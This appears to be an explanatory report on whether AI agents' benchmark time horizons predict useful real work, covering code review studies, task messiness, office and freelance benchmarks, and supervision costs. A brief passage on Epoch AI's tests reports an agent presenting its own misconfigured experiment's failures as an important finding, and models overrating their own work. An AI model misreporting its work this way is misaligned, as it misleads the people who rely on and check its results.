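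Forecasts of faster growth have a mixed record. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that progress in 2025 would be very rapid. That might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes on TH1. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, about six months later than in that scenario.

Cotra based her January 2026 forecast on the long-run trend of a little under two doublings a year. Starting from Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours, that trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she raised her forecast to 24 because growth might have sped up. Her forecast was close to the 27 hours METR measured in November. Her revised guess of more than 100 hours required growth near the fastest trend METR had published. Starting from 12 hours in February, doubling every 89 days would give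 almost 130 hours after ten months, while doubling every 3.6 months would give about 82.

The 12-hour horizon from February and the 27-hour horizon from November come from different task suites, and only because of that do they seem to show a doubling time of about eight months, more than twice METR's figure.

Forecasts look less accurate when compared with work inside AI companies. Naam finds that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapidly accelerating AI progress, implies an 80% horizon 111 times as long as OpenAI's on the company's own research tasks. Google's data give a similar ratio of 114. Some of the gap may come from the kind of work, but the growth rate also seems to contribute, since Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario predicted.

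## Checking whether software that passes tests is usable

METR and most coding benchmarks count a task as done when a scoring program accepts the result. But software maintainers also have to understand new code, change it later and keep it consistent with the rest of the codebase, and automatic tests check little of this.

The library agent's repair, for instance, passes all 40 tests but might treat every century year as an ordinary year. The program would then count one day too few for a book due on 28 February 2000 and returned on 1 March, because 2000 was a leap year. No test covers those dates. The agent may also have written its own leap-year rule when the project already had a calendar function, ignored the project's naming conventions, or left the old calculation in the manual. A careful maintainer would send the repair back for any of these faults.

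Contributors usually propose a change to a project's code by submitting a pull request. If the maintainers accept it, they merge it into the main version. Algorithmic scoring means running tests on the change, while in holistic scoring a reviewer judges whether the whole change is good enough to use.

### Two ways of scoring the same work

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two methods on 18 issues from real projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The projects' maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to resolve each issue, with a range of 20 minutes to four hours. METR gave the issues to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, in a basic scaffold.

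For the algorithmic score, METR ran the tests that came with the original human solutions, which the agent couldn't see. The agent passed them in 38% of its runs, give or take 19 percentage points. For the holistic score, METR staff reviewed one randomly chosen run for each of 15 issues. None was ready to merge, not even the four that had passed every test.

| Fault | Among 11 runs that failed the tests | Among 4 runs that passed |
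|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Important parts have no adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation is missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read or maintain | 64% | 50% |

The documentation figures exclude two tasks that didn't need documentation. Every run had at least three of the five faults. Runs that passed the tests had missing tests, poor documentation and formatting errors about as often as runs that failed. Four runs are too few for a precise comparison, but passing the tests doesn't seem to have predicted much about the quality of the rest of the work.

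In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting symbols such as emoji, which can consist of several characters. The agent's function did the same as the human-written one, but it was longer, included unnecessary checks, and didn't use an existing function for counting such symbols. The pull request also lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

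Another task asked for a function that applies an operation to each element of a list. The agent's version skipped empty positions and returned the list, whereas the human version did neither. The tests didn't cover these differences, and the METR reviewer couldn't tell from the instructions which behaviour was right, so someone who knew the project would have had to decide.

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to repair each of the 15 pull requests, and 26 minutes for each of the four that had passed the tests. Those 26 minutes are about a third of the 1.3 hours that the maintainers needed to do such work themselves. If the estimate is right, a solution that passes the tests saves a maintainer about 50 minutes, minus the time spent reviewing it. The repair times are very rough, because METR's reviewers judged them by comparing the agent's work with the human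 solution, and the original authors weren't involved.

Under algorithmic scoring, the agent succeeded on 38% of the tasks, close to the roughly 43% that a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes predicts for tasks of 1.3 hours. The 1.3 hours is also based on maintainers' time, so the tasks would count as longer on METR's usual scale. Unusually difficult programming therefore can't explain the low holistic score.

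METR took these tasks from an earlier trial whose result it wanted to explain. Experienced developers in that trial had worked more slowly with AI tools than without them, even though many of their tasks took about an hour and the agents of the time often succeeded at tasks of that length in tests. Time spent making the AI's work acceptable could explain part of the slowdown.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap for software in general. Both projects are mature, have hundreds of contributors and enforce strict standards, while a small internal tool may need no documentation. METR also did little to adapt the agent to the projects, and better instructions or a few good examples might have prevented some of the faults.

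### What maintainers would reject

In March 2026, METR (2026) published a larger study in which maintainers of projects used in SWE-bench Verified reviewed solutions by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR recruited the maintainers by email and paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews as high quality. The solutions came from Epoch AI's runs of the benchmark. Before the review, METR removed leftover debugging files, since nobody had told the agents to delete them.

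The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written contributions and would have rejected about half of the solutions that had passed the benchmark's tests. Many of the rejections were for functional errors that the tests had missed, rather than for style.

Maintainers can also be inconsistent or strict, so METR had them review the original human solutions too. This helps to separate faults in the agents' work from a reviewer's general reluctance to accept code.

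However, the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor whose pull request is rejected normally gets comments, makes changes and submits it again. The study therefore measures how often an agent's first version is good enough, and some of the rejected solutions might have been accepted after one round of comments and changes.

The increase from none of four acceptable solutions in one study to half in the other doesn't show that agents improved by that much. Even if maintainers would accept half of all solutions that pass the tests, a random sample of four would contain no acceptable ones about 6% of the time. The two studies also used different projects and reviewers.

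Tests can reject good solutions as well as accept bad ones, so it would also be wrong to estimate the rate of usable work by halving a SWE-bench Verified score. OpenAI found overly narrow tests in that benchmark, and some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the operating system or Python version. Suppose an agent passes on 80% of the problems and maintainers would accept half of those solutions. At least 40% of its solutions are then usable, and the share could be as high as 60% if all the failed ones were good.

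### A benchmark for mergeable code

Asking maintainers to review every new model's work would be slow and expensive. Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to put maintainers' standards into a reusable benchmark. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that correct code is now the minimum and that a benchmark should measure whether the maintainer would merge it.

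The agent receives a project's code and one issue, and works on the issue alone. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent's solution then has to satisfy hidden tests and a rubric that a maintainer wrote. The rubric covers whether the new code behaves correctly, breaks anything that worked before, and follows the project's style and conventions, and whether the software still builds cleanly.

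A written rubric sets the same standard for every model, whereas a tired or inconsistent reviewer may judge them differently. But a rubric only covers problems its author thought of. If the agent's list function returns something unexpected, a maintainer reading it might notice, but a rubric that doesn't mention return values would not cover the problem.

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026. The best score on it in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) is Claude Fable 5.2's 49.1%.

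FrontierCode's figure measures something different from METR's similar finding that maintainers would accept about half of the solutions that had already passed the tests. Most of METR's solutions were for fairly easy problems, whereas FrontierCode uses issues chosen for their difficulty and also counts solutions that fail the tests. Fable 5.2 may therefore produce mergeable code much more than half the time on everyday repairs.

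### Sixteen kinds of mess

Benchmark tasks usually have clear goals and a stable environment, so even a perfect review of finished code would miss some of the difficulty of real work. Kwa and colleagues (2025) listed 16 features of real work that benchmark tasks often lack, which they called "messiness". They gave each task in HCAST and RE-Bench one point for every feature it had.

A task may allow mistakes that the agent can't undo. An agent that deletes a company's only copy of its customer records has done permanent damage, whereas one that ruins a copy of a program can usually start again. The environment may also change during the task, as when colleagues edit the same files while the agent is working. Finally, the task may come with no way to check the result. A programmer can time a calculation before and after trying to make it faster, but has no equivalent measurement for whether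 an error message has become clearer.

The tasks average 3.2 out of 16 points for messiness, and none scores more than 8. Kwa and colleagues put writing a research paper at 9 to 15. The tasks are therefore much less messy than the work many readers have in mind when they see a time horizon.

Among tasks that take people equally long, agents did worse on the messier ones. Each additional point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8%. For example, if two jobs each take a person four hours but one has a vague goal and no test for success, an agent is less likely to complete that one.

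Models nevertheless improved at similar rates on messier and tidier tasks. Among tasks both shorter and longer than an hour, Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress on the messier ones was much slower or had levelled off. This bears on the objection that METR's tasks are unrealistic.

### Whether unrealistic tasks spoil the trend

Much of the criticism is about how people use METR's results. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to the tasks' lack of realism and describes how widely researchers, engineers and businesspeople share the chart. Many of them take it as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, but a chart of tidy software tasks can't support that conclusion on its own.

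Naam argues that the need for mechanical scoring biases evaluators toward clear-cut tasks and away from messy real work, even within computer science. For comparable models at 80% success, Naam finds that time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of each gap may come from the extrapolation rather than from the messiness of the work.

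An unrealistic test may still measure the pace of progress correctly. If horizons are always shorter on real work by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected, just as it is when baseliners are slow. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so it would delay progress on real work by only 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, or by just under three years if they double every seven months. Models have improved at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks, which supports this argument.

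Under this reply, the horizons still overstate what agents can do in real work today. The evidence for it also covers a narrow range of messiness, because the messiest tasks in the comparison had only half of the listed features. METR needed a score for every task, so the comparison provides no evidence about work whose quality only a person can judge.

There is reason to expect slower progress on that kind of work. Developers have made models better at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America points out that this method is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

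METR was less sure in 2025 that this would be a lasting obstacle. Its reviewers saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet make partial progress on documentation and code quality, so these skills could be improving as fast as programming, but from a lower starting point. If language models can judge such qualities well enough, developers can also use those judgements to train models.

Naam's data come closest to testing the reply on real work. OpenAI's internal horizon grew so slowly that its gap with the forecasts widened, which a constant factor can't easily explain. But that growth was measured over only four months, and the forecasts aren't METR measurements of the same models. On present evidence, the critics are right about the level of the horizons, but how fast they are growing is still in dispute.

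### Tasks that need judgement

In one judgement task from METR's November 2026 update, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is a sensible test for METR, which is worried about AI that automates research, because deciding what to measure is a large part of research. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

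Newsroom America reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The article doesn't define the bar, but plausibly a design meets it by being a reasonable attempt and is useful only if METR would want to run it. On that reading, the designs have improved noticeably without yet saving METR's researchers any work.

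Kinniment and colleagues also report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but it is difficult to say how fast. A move from below a bar to slightly above it can't be turned into a doubling time, and the bar depends on what METR's researchers think makes a good evaluation. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

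METR had noticed weak judgement in a strong model before. In June 2026, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed (METR, 2026). On a separate, more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. Partly because of observations that a pass rate wouldn't capture, METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

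*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers' preferences were clear, and asked models which proposal in each pair was better.

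Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so Fable 5 was probably somewhat better than chance and clearly worse than people. The test can't show whether the researchers were right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked.

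## Checking whether the hours hold for other professional work

Most paid work isn't software, and an agent's time horizon on software tasks may poorly predict how well it would do in accounting, law or design. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. An agent that can complete programming tasks that take a person a day might therefore manage only tasks that take a few minutes in some other job.

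### Time horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares nine benchmarks, on subjects from contest mathematics to self-driving cars. METR combined scores that others had published with whatever information it could find on how long the tasks take people. Few of the benchmarks had proper baselines, so many of the human times are rough.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Where the human times come from |
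|---|---|---|
| MATH | Contest mathematics | Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems and got 24 right |
| Mock AIME | A harder mathematics exam | METR divided the exam's 180 minutes among its 15 questions |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming puzzles | Kwa's own interview practice: about 8, 20 or 40 minutes, by difficulty |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | The average of two experts' times for each question |
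| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | The length of human demonstrations, adjusted for failures |
| Tesla FSD | Driving | The distance between driver interventions, at assumed speeds |

For many benchmarks, METR had only an agent's overall success rate. One number can't determine both the horizon and the slope of the success curve, so METR assumed the average slope from its own task suite. In that suite, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

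Suppose every OSWorld task took a person 155 seconds and an agent passed 40% of them. With METR's slope, the agent's 50% horizon would be 97 seconds. If doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by only 1.35, the horizon would be 61 seconds, which is not very different. But for an agent that passed 10%, the horizon would be 12 seconds with METR's slope and one second with the other. The further a score is from 50%, the more the horizon depends on a slope that nobody has measured, a problem METR warns about.

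With those reservations, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in programming, contest mathematics and science questions, doubling every two to six months. METR's own suite was in the middle of that group. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter, a couple of minutes at most, but were growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's driving software grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

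Poor aim with the mouse may explain some of agents' weakness in computer use. More than 75% of a sample of 550 failed OSWorld runs included inaccurate clicks, often after the agent had planned the right steps. METR doubts that this is the whole explanation, because agents also did badly on WebArena, where they can read the text of the page. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* uses OSWorld to explain why agents with horizons of around an hour hadn't automated every short task. OSWorld tasks take people about two minutes, and the best agents of the time still failed more than half of them.

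Computer use has since improved about as fast as METR's trend suggested. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which take people a median of 1.6 hours. With METR's assumed slope, that implies a horizon of a little over an hour. The horizon in March 2025 was about two minutes, so it has doubled five times in roughly a year and a half. This is only a rough check, because the tasks differ between the two estimates and Anthropic had changed some of them. Agents are also getting faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra needs roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task in simulations, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

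In some fields a time horizon makes no sense. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these results gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but that figure is close to meaningless because video length hardly affects accuracy. METR suspects that a question about a long video doesn't require many more steps than a question about a short one. It leaves a benchmark out of its main comparison if, for most models, doubling the task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

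All of this evidence except the driving data comes from benchmarks, which METR expects to be easier than real work in the same field. The benchmarks also cover only a narrow part of the economy. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, but METR's comparison covers hardly any of the skills they require.

### Work that clients and employers pay for

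*GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average and results in documents such as reports, spreadsheets and slides. Other experts from the same occupation compare the model's version with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

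At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied in about 71%.

These percentages measure something different from those on METR's curve. A model that wins or ties half the time is about as good as an experienced professional. An agent at its 50% time horizon passes a fixed mark on half of the tasks, which could be well below what a good professional manages. But a GDPval task comes with a clear brief and the files it needs, and the model usually gets one attempt. GDPval doesn't test whether the model can find out what a client wants, which professionals often have to do.

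Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, because many everyday tasks can't justify the price of the strongest models. Their benchmark of 206 tasks concentrates on fields where those models should matter most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. This is reasonable for tracking the strongest models, but it makes the benchmark a poor guide to most office work.

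The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is harder than GDPval because the agent has to deliver work that a paying client would accept. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, including architectural drawings, animations, games and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, and the average was about 29 hours because a few were very long. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

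In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

If success fell with length as it does on METR's tasks, a 41.3% success rate on projects of around 11.5 hours would mean a 50% horizon of about eight hours. METR measured 27 hours for the best public models on software and research tasks. But the rate of decline is a guess, since an agent that can't check how an animation looks may fail at a two-hour animation as often as at a 40-hour one.

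### A success rate that barely falls

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study of office work, found almost no relation between how long a task takes people and how often models succeed at it. The researchers started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and used GPT-4 to pick out tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then turned each task into realistic cases of about 150 words containing all the necessary information.

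Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered in at most 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation estimated how long each case would take a person and scored five models' answers from 1 to 9. They were not told that the answers came from AI. A score of 7 means the answer is barely good enough for a manager to accept without edits. After discarding about 43% of the data for poor quality, Mertens and colleagues had 60,845 scores on 6,648 tasks, with a median human time of 2.75 hours.

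Across all models, 60% of the answers scored 7 or more, and 27% got a 9, meaning better than an average worker's. The curve for a score of at least 7 is

ln(odds of success) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(human time in minutes)

So making a task ten times longer lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27. When Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's data, they got a drop of 1.08, four times as large. METR's curves for individual models are steeper, with a drop of around 2 for each tenfold increase, probably because combining strong and weak models flattens the curve. The O*NET curve crosses 50% at about 100 hours. The table compares it with a curve that crosses 50% at the same point but has the METR slope of 1.08.

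| Human time | O*NET slope (0.27) | METR slope (1.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 90% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 50% |

Both curves have a 50% horizon of 100 hours, but they imply very different reliability on short tasks. With the METR slope, a manager could expect few failures on tasks of a few minutes, but with the O*NET slope, nearly a third of even the six-minute tasks fail, and cutting the work into shorter pieces would hardly help. The 80% horizon on the O*NET curve is about three seconds, which is far outside the data and makes no sense as the length of an office task. METR's rule for excluding benchmarks would rule out calculating a time horizon from these results, because doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only about 1.08.

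A flat curve also makes progress look dramatic when it is measured in hours. Suppose a new model is about five percentage points more likely to succeed on tasks near the crossing point, with the same gain in log-odds at every other length. Its 50% horizon rises from 100 hours to about 150 with the METR slope, and to about 550 with the O*NET slope. Mertens and colleagues find that the length of task the best models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025. That doubling time is shorter than METR's 3.6 months, but the same gain in log-odds on the METR slope would give one of nearly 11 months. Mertens and colleagues prefer to report the success rate itself, which rose by eight to ten percentage points a year.

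They call this pattern a rising tide. In a crashing wave, by contrast, models quickly go from failing nearly all tasks of a certain length to completing nearly all of them. In their data, newer models were better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks. They project that, if the trend continues, the best models will do most of these tasks acceptably 88 to 97% of the time by 2030. They call this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

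Progress on the Remote Labor Index looks much more like a wave. The best score rose by almost 39 percentage points in 13 months, about four times as fast as the O*NET trend. Freelancers in the fields the index covers had much less warning than they would have had with a gradual rise.

### What could make the curve so flat

When Mertens and colleagues left out METR's shortest tasks, the slope only changed from 1.08 to 0.99. So the difference in slope doesn't arise because the O*NET tasks include nothing as short as METR's tasks of a few seconds, which strong models almost always pass.

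They think it more likely that the two sets contain different kinds of tasks. Most of METR's tasks have one correct outcome, such as a bug that is fixed or not, while an office task may have many acceptable answers. This difference could well matter, but the subject of the work doesn't seem to matter much. The slope for computer and mathematical occupations is 0.29, almost the same as for all occupations together. In half of the 22 job families, including law and healthcare support, the study detected no relation with length. If programming tasks also produce a flat curve here, the cause is probably how the study presents and scores the tasks.

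The text-only format is a strong candidate explanation. Suppose a site manager says that writing a safety plan takes three days, most of it spent walking the site and talking to contractors. In the study, the 150-word case already supplies the facts, and the model only has to write them up in a few hundred words. For a half-hour email, the writing is most of the job. Turning tasks into written cases may therefore shorten long tasks much more than short ones, leaving the models with work of similar length whatever the workers' estimates. The models also answer once, without tools, so they can't make an early mistake that ruins hours of later work.

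The 700-word limit probably didn't flatten the curve. The limit should hurt results most on long tasks, which would make the curve steeper, and 84% of the answers were under 600 words.

Lenient scoring could also flatten the curve, but only if the scorers miss bad work. A low pass mark alone would mostly raise the whole curve, and the slope is just as flat, 0.21, when only a 9 counts as success. The scorers could miss bad work because they read the answers without using them. Suppose they accept 75% of good answers and 45% of bad ones. If the true success rate falls from 80% on short tasks to 30% on long ones, the rate they report falls only from 69% to 54%. Flaws in a three-day plan are also harder to spot on a quick reading than flaws in an email, so the reported rate could fall even less.

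Errors in the workers' time estimates would have a similar effect. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference from METR. They consider errors that large implausible, but they may be too confident. If the workers' estimates are about as rough as those of METR's experts, 80% of which fall within a factor of four of the true length, a standard correction attributes about half of the variation in reported times to error. The true slope would then be about 0.54, twice the reported one, and somewhat larger errors would explain the rest of the difference.

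The Remote Labor Index is a useful comparison because it tested models from the same period on work of similar length. The O*NET curve predicts that 56% of answers to an 11.5-hour task would be acceptable without edits. On the Index's freelance projects, which have the same median length, the best agent of October 2025 succeeded 2.5% of the time. The projects are different and the standard is higher, but a gap that large suggests that the O*NET study mostly measures how well models write a plausible answer when someone has already gathered the facts. Models are good at that part of office work, but the study provides little evidence that they could do the rest of the job.

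### Trying to automate a research group

*How close is AI to taking my job* describes a first attempt at Epoch AI to test models on its own staff's work. One researcher, Anson Ho, picked three tasks that people there had done. The agents failed all three, although Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, expanded this into a regular test. Its tasks include planning research projects, running a pilot experiment and designing graphics. The models have to find the context and use the tools that an employee would. Epoch AI scores the results against a rubric that lists the requirements it would expect an employee's work to meet. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

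In October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. All of their work would still have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. Meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean saving 65% of the time, because the models may have met the easier ones. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

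One missed requirement can also spoil the rest of the work. In the pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee who received that report would have to notice the mistake, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusions, however well the agent had done everything else. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, while a human designer made a simple one.

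Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch AI has partly automated that task and removed it from the test. Removing it makes sense for finding out what models can't yet do, but it lowers the average score. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the score could stay near 65% even as agents take over more of the work.

In November Epoch AI tested six models, including two newly released ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index built from many benchmarks can evidently miss a large difference in how useful two models are to one employer.

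The models relied on familiar ideas in their research, tended to settle for their first attempt, and had difficulty picking out what mattered in the results. They also rated their own work above better work by people, which is a reason not to let a model do the scoring. But on one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level that Epoch AI would expect from a contractor. METR's hours also come from timing contractors, so an agent could match the person METR timed and still fall short of what Epoch AI expects from its own staff.

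## Working out how much supervision the agent still needs

An agent that completes a 12-hour task saves its user less than 12 hours, because someone has to explain the task, check the result and deal with any failure. The time horizon doesn't include this work.

### From 12 hours of work to three hours saved

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take an employee 12 hours. The employee spends one hour writing the instructions and two hours checking the result. If the agent has failed, the employee does the whole task by hand. The expected human time is

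1 + 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 9 hours

so delegating the task saves three hours on average. The general formula is

hours saved = p × T − s − c

where p is the agent's success rate, T is the time the employee would need, s is the time it takes to specify the task, and c is the time it takes to check the result. Delegation breaks even when p equals (s + c) / T, which is 25% in this example.

The saving changes a good deal with the assumptions:

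| Change to the example | Expected human time | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 9 hours | 3 |
| The agent succeeds 80% of the time | 5.4 hours | 6.6 |
| The agent succeeds 25% of the time | 12 hours | 0 |
| Checking takes half an hour | 7.5 hours | 4.5 |
| Checking takes six hours | 13 hours | −1 |
| The employee can repair failed work in four hours | 5 hours | 7 |
| The employee could do the task alone in four hours | 5 hours | −1 |

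The last row matters when reading a time horizon because METR's hours estimate how long a task takes someone with little context on the project, and a maintainer may be far faster. People who know a project well enough to check the agent's work quickly may therefore gain the least from delegating to it.

It also helps to know which tasks the agent will fail. Suppose the agent always completes one kind of 12-hour task and always fails another, and the two kinds are equally common. An employee who delegates everything saves three hours per task on average. An employee who can tell the two kinds apart, and delegates only the kind the agent completes, saves nine hours on each delegated task, or 4.5 hours per task overall.

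### Failures that nobody notices

If the employee catches only three quarters of the failures, rather than all of them as assumed so far, the expected human time falls to 7.5 hours because the employee redoes fewer tasks. But a fifth of the results the employee accepts are then faulty.

Suppose each of these faults later takes 20 hours to fix, 12 to redo the task and eight to undo the damage. The expected human time is then 10 hours. It is 11 hours without any check and nine with the thorough check, which catches everything. The thorough check saves time only if a fault discovered late takes more than 16 hours to fix. For work that is easy to replace and harmless when wrong, the employee would do better to skip the check and fix faults when people report them.

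An error found late takes more work to correct when other results already depend on it. OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematics on 6 October 2026, then withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others the next day. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that relied on it.

### Why longer tasks mean longer reviews

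If an agent's 50% horizon doubles from 12 hours to 24, its success rate on 12-hour tasks rises only from 50% to about 60%, assuming a slope of 0.6, the same as Opus 4.6's. In the original example, the time saved grows from three hours to 4.2.

Users may respond by delegating longer tasks instead. If specifying and checking still take a quarter of a task's length, a 24-hour task needs six hours of the employee's time and saves another six. Both figures are double those for a 12-hour task, so the employee still saves only a quarter of the work. Checking may also grow faster than the task, since the reviewer has to understand how more parts fit together. If checking takes six hours instead of four, the saving falls from six hours to four.

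Some tasks are also too long to be worth delegating in one piece. With a 12-hour horizon and the same assumptions, delegating a 40-hour task saves about three hours, no more than delegating a 12-hour one, and delegating a 75-hour task saves nothing.

People delegate longer tasks as agents improve. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold. More than 10% of users also ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Running agents in parallel adds to the checking. If a 12-hour task takes two hours to check, a user whose five agents each finish one in a day has ten hours of checking to do.

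Scientists already spend some of the time they save with AI on supervising it. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report from OpenAI and academic partners in which much of the work shifted from writing code to verifying results. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that scientists using ChatGPT asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. They did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise, so the checking falls most heavily on experts, who have the least time for it.

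### Delegated research at OpenAI

OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete tasks for its own researchers without anybody stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures published in November:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

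OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from September, describes an "agentic classifier", an AI system that judged whether the agents had succeeded by looking for evidence of how each task had turned out. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome remained uncertain, which probably removed much of the work whose quality is hard to judge. The November figures come from an updated version of the method. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March could partly reflect better choices of task.

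If the two groups of tasks typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the October figures imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. The best public models reached 27 hours on TH2. Some of that gap comes from how success is defined. METR's tasks include all the necessary information, while a researcher may leave something out and have to supply it later. The agent then no longer counts as having worked unaided, even if it finishes the task.

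Human help makes a large difference. In the September report, over half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. A researcher who steps in at the right moment can often avoid the full redo that the saving formula assumes.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. If the researcher has to redo a three-hour task in full whenever the agent fails, delegating it saves time on average only if specifying and checking take less than 142 minutes at the higher rate, or 45 minutes at the lower one. Monitoring work still needs to be checked despite its higher success rate, since a missed problem could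 waste an expensive training run.

Running time is an even worse measure of the saving. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and that researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop". In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the median respondent valued the agents at about a 1.7-fold increase in each person's output. This figure is based only on opinion, but it is far below the 5.7 extra workers per researcher that the running time might suggest.

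### How long agents run before someone steps in

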